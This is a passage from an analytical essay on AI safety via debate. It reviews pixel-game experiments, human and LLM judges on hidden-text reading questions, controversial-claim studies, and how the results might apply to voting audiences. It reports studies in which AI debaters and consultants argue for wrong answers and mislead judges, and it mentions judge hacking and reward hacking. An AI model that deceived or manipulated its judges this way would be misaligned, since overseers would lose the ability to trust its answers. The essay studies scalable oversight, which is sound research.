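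Later theory has relaxed some of these assumptions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, while people judge only a fixed number of steps. For a long legal contract, a person might need to read only a few sentences. The honest system must still be able to write out its reasoning in a form that people could check in full, given enough time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) includes a proof that the judge need inspect only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. These results limit how much a judge has to read, but they don't make the judge reliable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still represents human judgement as a function that returns a yes or no to any question, although real people are less dependable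 than that, especially when tired.

### Guessing a digit from six pixels

AI systems in 2018 couldn't yet argue well enough to test the proposal in words, so OpenAI's researchers used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw a digit that was hidden from the judge. One named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had four or six. They couldn't misstate a pixel and could reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke.

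The judge is a classifier, a neural network that gives each digit from 0 to 9 a score. The debater whose declared digit scores higher wins. The researchers trained the classifier beforehand on pixels chosen at random. The debaters chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge's scores, without any training of their own. This approximates very strong play. The researchers also ran a version in which the liar didn't have to declare a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

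| Pixels shown | Accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar not committed to a digit | Debate, liar committed to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The main result, in the last column, is that debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels but between only two in the debate. On the other hand, the researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. The middle column gives a fairer comparison, since the judge chose among all ten digits there too, and the gains were 11.5 points with six pixels and 15 with four.

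Making the liar commit to one digit added another 25.5 points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. It also made the order of play matter less. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when it went first and 68.4% when it went second. With commitment, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating a large effect of order as a warning that the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. An organiser with two LLMs could easily check for this by running the debate in both orders before the audience arrives.

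Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5, for instance, easily passed for an 8. OpenAI's researchers thought the rules were probably the cause. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels with ink.

A fixed classifier is a poor substitute for a human judge. A person can start with an opinion about the answer, get tired or be charmed by a debater. They also have to decide which statements to believe, while every pixel given to the classifier is guaranteed to be accurate. However, the classifier was trained on random pixels and processes the debaters' pixels as if they were random too. A person might do better here because they would suspect that the liar had picked pixels to mislead.

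The experiment also didn't compare debate with a single adviser. Six helpful pixels chosen by one honest program would presumably beat six random ones too, so the results don't show that two debaters are better than one. A later project, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, aimed to measure more than whether debate beats random selection.

### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

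The proposal rests on the premise that, in front of a human judge, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The argument for this premise is that a lie has to fit with everything that is true, and the liar doesn't know which part the opponent will attack.

OpenAI's researchers illustrated this with another picture game, played by people. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest player says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar answers that it is a blade of grass next to a dog. But a blade of grass should show more green above or below that spot, so the liar has to invent something else, until the argument comes down to a pixel that the honest player can reveal. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, and usually limited the judge's questions to give the liar a chance.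 They played it informally and reported no figures. The argument in this game also always ends in an indisputable fact, while a debate about ambulance fees may not.

For the premise to hold in practice, several things have to be true at once:

- The honest debater must be able to find the flaw. It may fail if its opponent is much stronger, or if the argument is an obfuscated one, a weakness that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) was written to address.
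- It must have a reason to point the flaw out, which is why the rewards are zero-sum.
- The refutation must fit into the debate.
- The judge must accept a good refutation, even one that contradicts their prior belief.
- The judge's opinion must settle. If every new statement swings it to the other side right up to the end, the last speaker wins.
- Training must produce strong debaters and keep them strong. Two systems might both become honest, lose the ability to expose lies for lack of practice, and then be defenceless when one of them starts lying again.

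Kovařík and Carey studied the time limit in a mathematical model based on the pixel game. In the model, the answer to a question depends on a number of facts, and each argument truthfully reveals one. If each side has N turns, the true answer wins whenever it depends on N facts or fewer, because an honest debater can reveal them all. If it depends on even one more fact, the judge can end up completely wrong.

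Suppose the ambulance fee will work only if five conditions hold. All five do, but the judge initially gives each a 50% chance. With three turns, the debater in favour can establish three of them, while the opponent talks about something else. The judge still sees only a 25% chance that the other two both hold, and so sides with the opponent.

An opponent can also waste the honest side's turns by raising problems that have solutions. Alice's passport objection is an example. Bob had to use a turn to answer it, and if he had run out of turns, Alaska would have won.

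Their model gives better results for lists of pros and cons. If the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, their weights simply add up:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + N strongest arguments for − N strongest arguments against.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so a judge who thinks both answers equally likely starts at zero. The order of speaking makes no difference here, and the judge's error depends only on the arguments each side had no time to make. A short debate therefore favours a side with a few strong arguments over one with many small ones. For example, one death caused by the fee is a strong argument, while the fee's benefits may be minutes saved on thousands of calls.

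*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier whose effect depends on the judge. Judges who are willing to change their minds when someone points out a bias may reach better verdicts than they could alone, while those who welcome whatever confirms the bias invite judge hacking. The article suggests, as an intuition, that debate helps when judges are above some threshold of ability and does harm when they are below it. Later experiments with human judges have tested the premise directly, with mixed results.

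OpenAI's researchers admitted that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. But they argued that AI systems trained by other methods can also learn to fool whoever rewards them, and that debate at least gives another system a reason to expose the deception. This is a fair answer if the conditions above hold, but otherwise the training produces skilled persuaders.

Irving also co-wrote the 2025 safety case sketch, which is more restrained. Buhl and colleagues don't think a strong safety argument based on debate is possible yet, and they expect reliable human judgement to be one of the hardest parts. They exclude value judgements and limit their sketch to questions about AI research, partly because they expect moral and emotional bias to matter less there.

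### When the judge is a crowd

The proposal deals with one judge at a time. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is mainly about the values of an individual, on the grounds that even this case is hard enough. OpenAI's researchers suggested that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be more reliable than one judge. Voting can greatly reduce some errors, but it can also amplify others. If 101 judges each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each judge's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. People in a hall also hear the same speeches and each other's laughter, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

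A large audience is a bigger problem when the question involves values. In the holiday debate, Bob could say "you prefer too hot to too cold" because there was only one traveller, who knew whether it was true. In an audience of 200, some people will prefer too cold to too hot. A debater who needs a majority will choose the arguments that matter to undecided voters, so the one line of argument the audience hears may never address what the others care about.

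Narrowing a debate to one disputed point can reverse a crowd's verdict. Suppose three people will support the ambulance fee only if it would both cut needless calls and leave serious calls unaffected. One believes both claims, another believes only that it would cut needless calls, and the third believes only that it would leave serious calls unaffected. Two of the three accept each claim, so an opponent who challenges either one loses the vote on it, even though two of the three oppose the fee. This can't happen with a single consistent judge. An organiser who uses the 2018 format should therefore have the audience vote on the motion itself, even if the debate has come down to one claim.

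The proposal also differs from a town hall in when people judge. In the proposal, they judge during training, and the large number of verdicts is supposed to make the systems honest. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the systems keep debating after training without a human judge, and users trust an answer if the opponent finds no flaw in it. At a town hall, people judge only after training, and their votes don't change the systems unless a developer uses them for further training. One system may catch the other's mistakes, but the audience has to trust that whoever trained the systems rewarded them for doing so.

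## Human judges who could not read the source text

In 2022, researchers at New York University began testing whether debate helps people find the truth. They used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Experiments over the next two years used the same stories with different debaters, judges and rules, and the results went from no benefit to a large one.

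### Short arguments, no gain

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for assigned answers, right or wrong. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look through the story in that time. For some questions they saw only the story, for others the story and the quotations, and for the rest the story, the quotations and the arguments.

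Across three groups of questions, the judges' accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, 72% to 74% with the quotations, and 68% to 72% with the arguments as well. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of 91 judges said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

One possible reason was that the two sides hadn't replied to each other. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, had ten writers add counter-arguments. They hired 32 judges, kept the better half, and gave them five minutes. These 16 judges picked the correct answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also read the first arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. They abstained in 7% to 8% of cases.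 The small decline may be due to chance, but there was clearly no improvement.

One of the questions was "What is the main concern of the alien ship?" In shortened form, a judge saw this:

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | To deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters | To deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them |
| Argument | The ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. | Bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. |
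| Quotation | "My masters will be displeased" | The same line |
| Reply | The story never mentions bounty hunters, and the masters want to study the passengers. | The ship is a trap that the masters, probably bounty hunters, set for these passengers. |
| Quotation | "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." | "like rabbits in a snare" |

The correct answer is A. The best evidence is the line about questioning the passengers, which side A produced only in its reply.

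### Experienced debaters

In 2023, Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. They hid the story from the judges, let them ask questions, and let them decide when to end the debate. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, including 12 members of the university's debate team.

After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. The final score was

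score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who ended at 80% after continuing twice scored −0.42. One who gave the correct answer only a 5% chance lost 4.3 points before any penalty. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, and the debates took fewer rounds (2.7 against 4.0). Their average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Consultancy judges would have done better on average by declaring 50% at the outset, which would have scored −1. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time.

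This was the first clear success with human judges, but the evidence isn't especially strong. If the two methods were equally good, a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in 25. Six participants were members of the research team. The team also started the consultancies four months after the debates, although the delay probably helped consultancy because the judges had more practice by then.

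Debate's benefit over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 kept repeating itself, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, so having an opponent to rebut it added little. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

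### LLM debaters selected for persuasiveness

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results from LLMs. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument. Another copy, which couldn't see the story, estimated how likely each was to convince a judge, and the one it rated highest went into the debate.

In one debate, an LLM had to show that the narrator of a story doesn't regard a man called Gorb as a hero. One version quoted the narrator's curt "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." and received an estimate of 99.98%. Another quoted a remark in which the narrator half admires Gorb's cleverness, and received 95%.

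The researchers trained and selected 21 human judges from a group of 30. The judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions, each after three rounds with a limit of 900 words in total. Their accuracy was 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. With no help, on a different set of 24 questions, it was 60%. People were considerably more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo, which scored 76%, 54% and 48% respectively as the judge.

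Khan and colleagues also wanted to know whether more persuasive debaters are more misleading. They held a tournament between 20 versions of four LLMs and gave each an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess:

expected win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)).

The main GPT-4-Turbo debater had a rating of 141 and a version of GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60, so the formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of their debates. An AI judge reached the correct answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive, but less often when consultants were more persuasive. Selection made arguments for both answers more convincing, but in debate the side with the correct answer gained more, presumably because the story contained more evidence for it. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated.

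This partly answers the worry that debate produces skilled deceivers, at least when the deceiver has an equally skilled opponent and both must use quotes that software can check against the text.

### Why verified quotations matter

Khan and colleagues used a simple program to check quotations. It ignored punctuation and capital letters, looked for an exact match in the story, and labelled each quotation as verified or unverified. Judges were supposed to trust only the verified ones. Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a scene, and the judge would have no way to find out.

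The researchers tested how much the quotations contributed, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Compared with debates that allowed both arguments and quotations, accuracy was lower with arguments alone and much higher with quotations alone. Parrish and colleagues had similarly found that human judges did no better with both than with quotations alone. Debaters who can only quote are much like the programs in OpenAI's pixel experiment, which could choose what to reveal but couldn't misstate it. Among Khan's human judges, 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

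An exact match shows only that the quoted words are in the story. Both sides in the debate about the ship quoted the same line and drew different conclusions from it. A quotation also can't prove that something is missing from the story, and side A's best point was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The judge can believe this because side B would surely have quoted any mention of them. An opponent's silence can therefore reassure the judge in a way that a single adviser can't.

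A live audience has no single text to check against. A debate on the ambulance fee would draw on call records, the city budget and studies from other cities, some of which might be wrong or contradict each other. In the experiments, everything in the story counted as true. The closest substitute would be a set of documents that both sides accept in advance, with software that finds each quoted passage and shows it on a screen with the surrounding paragraph. This would expose invented figures, but it wouldn't show whether a study of a larger city applies to the audience's own.

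### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | 72–74% (quotations only) | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 5 minutes | 74.8% (quotations only) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
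| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Quotations only | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |

One difference is that Parrish's judges could read the story. They could look for the answer themselves and had well-chosen quotations with or without the arguments, so the arguments could add little. But this doesn't explain why Khan's judges, who couldn't read the story, reached 84% to 88% accuracy, while Parrish's reached about 72%. Effort probably explains part of that gap. Parrish's judges typically finished in about a minute, while Khan's spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, including practice rounds, an average of at least nine minutes each.

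The skill of the debaters also seems to matter, since students outperformed GPT-4 in 2023 and a better model did well a few months later. But in their first trial run, Khan and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael's team, without selecting the best arguments, and debate still beat consultancy. The instructions given to the model, or the judges themselves, may explain why the two teams' results differed.

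Length made little difference to judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues tested arguments of about 100 words and of more than 300 words on human judges, and accuracy in their debates stayed between 86% and 92% across the trial runs and the main test. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that AI judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. It takes about six minutes to read 900 words aloud, which is short enough for a live audience. But judges need to hear the replies. In a quarter of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, they had stopped after the opening statements.

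Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate in debates with and without questions. I would have expected questions to help, because a judge can use them to steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. In consultancy, the judge has to draw out whatever a dishonest adviser is hiding, and failure to do so contributed to 74% of the mistakes. In a debate, the opponent can volunteer that evidence. There, the honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of the mistakes. An organiser may have good reasons to take questions from the audience, but these experiments provide no evidence that doing so improves verdicts.

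### Whether hiding the text creates the benefit

A sceptic could say that hiding the text creates the benefit, since a judge who is kept from reading a story will gain from hearing parts of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call this limit on the judge artificial. They tested debate on nine sets of questions. Only three involved a hidden text, and the rest covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. All the judges were LLMs, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

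When the source text was hidden from the judge, debate beat consultancy, and all but the weakest judge did better with debate than with no help. Judges did best when they could read the text. On tasks without a hidden text, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. It helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate. Khan and colleagues had found similar results in their own tests without a hidden text, where debate did worse than a single model on nine of ten question sets.

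The sceptic is therefore largely right about comparisons between debate and no help, such as the rise from 60% to 88% in Khan's study. The comparison with consultancy holds up better. Consultancy judges couldn't read the story either and could receive just as much text, so the hidden text alone can't explain why they scored ten points lower than debate judges.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, though, that consultancy is probably easy to beat because its adviser is often wrong. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a fairer comparison, in which an AI judge reads arguments from two advisers, one for each answer, who don't reply to each other. On hard questions, accuracy was 56.7% with one adviser, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with debate, so more than half of debate's gain over one adviser came from hearing both sides.

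Defenders of the hidden-text setting reply that it imitates a gap in expertise. For example, a patient has to decide on a treatment without having read what the doctor has read. In the human debates, Michael's judges saw 3.5% of a story on average, which suggests that debate could also work with evidence far too long for a judge to read.

I think this reply is only half right. A judge who spent half an hour with the story would know everything the debaters know, whereas a patient who read every paper on their disease still wouldn't understand it as a doctor does. The setting imitates not having read something, so it provides little evidence about judges who couldn't follow the material even if they read it. For a public audience, however, not having read the documents is often the main problem. Most people at the town hall could understand the ambulance budget, but few will have read it.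 The experiments were designed to model people supervising AI systems that reason better than they do, but they may be a better model of a town hall.

### When the debater chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues also looked at debates in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway. They asked the model each question directly, then reused the existing debates, treating the side that matched its answer as the one it had chosen. The model's answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

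A single adviser that chose its side in this way was about as convincing when wrong as when right. When the adviser had an opponent, AI judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but they also rejected some of the right ones.

Suppose the model is right on 88 questions out of 100. With a single adviser, a judge might accept 84 of the 88 right answers and reject 2 of the 12 wrong ones, giving 86 correct verdicts. With an opponent, the same judge might accept 78 and reject 7, giving 85. The totals are almost the same, but the judge accepts 10 wrong answers without an opponent and 5 with one. On questions with a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues found higher overall accuracy with the single adviser. If an AI system is usually right and argues for what it takes to be true, an audience may learn as much from it alone, and the opponent mainly helps the audience catch its errors.

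### What later work changed

Khan found that persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found the same effect, but it was smaller, and they saw little sign of it on questions without a hidden text.

The warning about persuasive consultants looks stronger. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), LLMs tried to persuade people one to one, without an opponent. Telling the truth was less of an advantage for LLMs than for human persuaders, and it was no advantage when the listener had little confidence in an answer. Judges who cannot read the source text are nearly always in that position. In 91% of Michael's debates, they began with 45% to 55% confidence in either answer.

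The doubts about debate without a hidden text came from experiments with AI judges, and human judges may respond differently. In 2026, Carro and colleagues hid no text from their human judges, who became more accurate after a debate. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed.

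## Human judges who already hold a view

In the hidden-text experiments, most judges began near 50% confidence because they knew nothing about the story. People who attend a public debate on vaccines or ambulance fees usually already have an opinion. Two research teams have tested debate on judges who already have opinions, using factual claims with known answers.

### COVID-19 claims

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States about where COVID-19 came from and whether vaccines and masks work, then chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

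Each judge read a claim, such as that talking releases droplets which can stay in the air for 8 to 14 minutes, then marked it true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o then debated the claim over three rounds, or a single copy acted as consultant. Judges could ask questions in both formats, and at the end they gave their answer and confidence again. The models could cite web pages, including sources of misinformation, but the judges couldn't read the pages. The team collected 448 usable sessions of each kind, each lasting about 11 minutes.

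Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Before the debates, sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges (62.0% compared with 64.2%), since a person's view of vaccines has little bearing on questions such as how long droplets stay in the air. Debate improved both groups by about seven points. The paper's summary gives a benefit of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and only 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures are gaps between final accuracy after debate and final accuracy after consultancy. They differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate (63.4% to 55.9%) and sceptics more accurate (59.3% to 64.3%). The sceptics' 4.7-point gap could easily be due to chance, and more than half of it was there at the start, when sceptics in the debates were already 2.7 points ahead of those in the consultancies.

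The design favours debate because the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. All 68 judges did their consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were barely more accurate before the sessions, but careful readers may gain more from an exchange of arguments.

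### Judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person only one session. Their study, accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS for 2026, involved 507 people and ten scientific developments that most of the public knows little about, such as mirror molecules and images of black holes.

A judge first chose between two general statements, for instance that humans have or haven't managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. The judge then chose between two more specific statements, either that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will tend to pick the second. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements. One pointed to Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and the other argued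 that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. After the debate, the judge chose again.

| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |
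| True general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is the main result. If debate had no effect, a change this large would occur about three times in a hundred. But the starting figure depends partly on the design. When more judges held a true general belief than a false one, or the reverse, the team randomly removed people from the larger group to keep the two roughly balanced. Judges with a false general belief tend to get the specific question wrong too, so the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. Some judges may have become unsure and guessed, which would also have moved the group towards 50%. With 92 judges, the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing.

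The judges who began with the false general belief improved most, from 9 correct answers out of 45 to 20, which is still worse than chance. Neither half of the sample shows a significant improvement on its own.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't, but they report no direct statistical comparison of the two for human judges. This matters because a significant change and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. The percentages correspond to 53 right answers out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy. By a rough calculation, two equally good methods would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The difference between the two changes (up 16 points, down 2.5) is stronger evidence, since chance would produce it only about one time in 30. But that comparison favors debate because accuracy in the debate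 condition started ten points lower.

To test whether a debate on one question helps people with a related one, the team had another 89 judges read a debate and then answer a different question on the same general topic, such as the meaning of an aircraft accident in 2000. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original questions beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment. However, the result doesn't differ significantly from guessing, and the true difference between the two experiments could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction, so transfer is possible but unproven.

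### Keeping right answers

The two studies agree more closely on how debate helps than on how much it helps. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, about a fifth of the judges in each format switched from the wrong answer to the right one (19 of 92 in debate and 16 of 80 in consultancy). Debate judges were less likely to give up a right answer. Of those who started out right, 4 of 38 switched to the wrong answer, compared with 18 of 41 consultancy judges.

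Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern among mainstream judges, who went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptics showed no clear difference between the two formats. Across all judges, debate didn't correct significantly more wrong answers than consultancy, however confident the judges were at the start. When a judge started with the right answer and a lone consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only about half the time.

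An opponent therefore seems to help mostly by protecting people from a persuasive case for something false. This is useful, but it is a smaller achievement than changing the minds of people who are already mistaken, which many people would hope for from a public debate.

Debate also left judges with a more realistic sense of how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score:

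Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²,

where confidence runs from 0 to 1 and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges went from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. After consultancy, in other words, their stated confidence was a worse guide than no opinion at all. In the study by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose by 16 points after consultancy although accuracy didn't improve. It rose by about ten points after debate.

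### Counting votes by confidence

If some people know more than others, a vote could give them more weight. Suppose three people at the town hall judge the claim that ambulance fees reduce needless calls, and the claim is true. Ana says it is true with a confidence of 90, while Ben and Cleo say it is false with confidences of 40 and 35. By majority vote, the group wrongly rejects the claim two to one. In a confidence-weighted vote, which adds up the confidence on each side, the group correctly accepts it by 90 to 75. If the claim had been false, the same method would have let Ana overrule two people who were correct.

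Carro and colleagues report that weighted voting raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for people in their paper. With simple majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. The researchers simulated these votes by sorting answers that people had already given in three of the experiments into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The voting result therefore reuses data from the main experiment and doesn't confirm it independently.

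The advantage of weighting is also tiny. It was ahead by two groups out of 72 both before and after the debate, and each method gained 14 correct groups. Voting also added little to individual accuracy. In the three experiments that supplied the answers, 54% to 63% of judges were right on their own after the debate.

A group's starting beliefs mattered far more than the method of counting. After the debate, the majority was right in 83.3% of groups where at least two of the three members began with the true general belief, compared with 41.7% of groups where at least two began with the false one.

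A larger audience doesn't necessarily solve this. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, gives a formula for how much a panel's error varies:

variance = (1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ],

where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With no correlation, the variance shrinks steadily as judges join. With a correlation of 0.2, an audience of 200 averages out its errors only about as well as five independent judges would. The AI judges in that study shared most of their mistakes, and the best panel of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

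Confidence-weighted voting also depends on voters reporting their confidence honestly. The participants in these experiments could do so because they had no stake in the outcome, and their confidence carried some information. Carro and colleagues found that judges with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges in the same pool. At a town hall, people who care about the result would soon learn to report 100 regardless of how confident they were. Michael's scoring rule, which penalised unjustified confidence, would discourage this, but only on questions whose answer eventually becomes known.

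### Talking it over

In another experiment, Carro and colleagues had people read a debate, answer alone, and then join small chat groups to discuss it. A coordinator used neutral prompts to encourage everyone to take part and closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1.

The team also tried groups of one person and two LLMs, with each LLM arguing for one of the answers. The participants didn't know who or what they were talking to. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance, and they again became more confident.

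Discussion might have helped more if the members had known different things. They had all read the same 600 words or so, and few had any background in the subject, so they probably had little to teach each other. A town hall could include people with relevant experience, such as a paramedic or someone who once hesitated to call an ambulance. Even so, an organiser who wants the vote to reflect the debate should collect it before people start discussing it. Discussion afterwards may have other benefits, but in this experiment it mostly made people surer of what they already thought.

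### AI judges with human beliefs

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge debates using personas that matched real participants' age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. GPT-4o was right in 78.5% of debates with these personas and 69.8% without them, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

The comparison is slightly uneven, because the debaters knew the AI judge's persona but nothing about the human judges. When the debaters didn't know the persona either, the AI judges were still 77.3% accurate. They were clearly better at the task, but this doesn't make them good models of the people they imitated. They gave the same answer as the human judge in 66.1% of debates, no more often than GPT-4o did without a persona (67.9%). Two judges with accuracies of 77.3% and 70.1% would still agree about 61% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated.

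In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people gave their opinion on a topic such as universal basic income, read three comments and gave their opinion again. LLMs with matching personas reproduced the changes poorly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked eight models whether a reply to a post would change the poster's view, and all eight models' predictions agreed only slightly with what had happened. An organiser could reasonably use AI judges to look for weak arguments in a rehearsal, but shouldn't expect them to predict the vote.

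The AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues gave mixed results. Most of the models already knew the facts, so debate could add little. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be chance, and that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second.

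To imitate mistaken judges, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then got 13.1% of the specific questions right before the debate and 8.1% after it, whereas people with a false belief had improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models were told both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their answer if the arguments were strong enough. The researchers acknowledge that these instructions conflict, and the models may have kept some wrong answers just because they were following the first one.

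The effect of group discussion among AI judges depended on who was in the group. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, and did not have to agree, gained six points from discussion. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) relies on AI judges in training, but these results don't settle whether they can replace people there.

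### What a voting audience could expect

Suppose 200 people attend a debate on a factual question, and 160 of them hold a false general belief about the topic. If they behaved like the judges in the main experiment by Carro and colleagues, about 57 would have the right answer beforehand and 99 afterwards. The debater on the true side would have gained 42 votes and still lost, 99 to 101. If only 140 people held the false belief, the true side would win narrowly, with 104 votes. On factual questions where most of the audience starts out wrong, the change in the vote may be a better measure of the debate's effect than the final majority. Organisers could also publish how many people switched in each direction, which would show whether the debate had corrected mistakes or had mainly talked people out of right answers.

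A real audience would probably do worse than these judges. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Rahman and colleagues screened theirs even more heavily. The participants read the arguments alone, without applause or a synthetic voice, and could reread a sentence they had missed. A speaker can also exploit habits such as deference to jargon, which *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested on six LLMs.

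### Motions with no known answer

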